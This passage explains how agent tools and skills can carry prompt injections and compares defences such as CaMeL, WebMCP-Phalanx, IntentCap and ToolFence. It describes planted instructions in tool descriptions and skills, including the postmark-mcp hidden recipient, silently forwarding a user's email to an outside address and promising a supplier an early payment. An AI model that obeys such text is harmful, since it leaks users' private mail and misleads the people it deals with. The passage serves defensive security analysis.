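The planning model has to read tool descriptions to know what it can call. If the description of the bookkeeper's currency converter included a sentence about where to send suppliers' emails, the model would read that too. Malicious code is a problem even when the plan is correct. The postmark-mcp server, for example, added its hidden recipient only after the agent called it. A malicious server that supplied its own labels could also mark hostile text as trusted.

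*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) is designed for tools that may be dishonest. A quarantined agent inspects each tool's description at registration, and inspects suspicious results before the privileged agent receives them. This agent might catch the converter's sentence, but it relies on a model's judgement, so it does not offer the kind of guarantee that CaMeL's interpreter does.

Skills bring back the original dilemma. If CaMeL's planner read the email assistant's skill, the skill's author could add a step that forwarded every message to an outside address. If only the quarantined model read it, the agent could not follow the skill's procedure.

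Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, propose a way out that does not class the whole skill as either instruction or data. In their system, IntentCap, each part of an action must come from a particular source:

| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| The user | The goal, the chosen files, the destinations and any approvals |
| The skill | The steps |
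| The tool's definition | The form of the call |
| Results and documents | The values that fill it |

A model proposes a short-lived permission for each action, and ordinary software checks that every part of that permission came from the right source. If the email skill says to forward messages to an outside address "for monitoring", the agent may plan to do it, but the software finds no such address in the bookkeeper's request and refuses. The bookkeeper could still authorise replies to whoever sent a message. *ToolFence* (2026) also ties permission to a particular task, tool and set of inputs, and reports much lower overhead than CaMeL because the agent keeps its ordinary way of working.

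Zheng and colleagues assume that the text of skills and MCP servers may be hostile, so IntentCap fits the threat of malicious extensions more closely than CaMeL does. They replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. Most of this protection came from keeping the four sources separate. When they treated all four as equally trusted, the software accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%).

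These preliminary results come from recorded events. The team has not yet measured how often attacks succeed against a working agent, how much the checks slow it down, or what happens when an attacker targets the software that labels the sources. A skill can also do harm without choosing a destination. IntentCap would let the email skill shape the wording of a reply, so the skill's author, if hostile, could still have the assistant promise a supplier an early payment.
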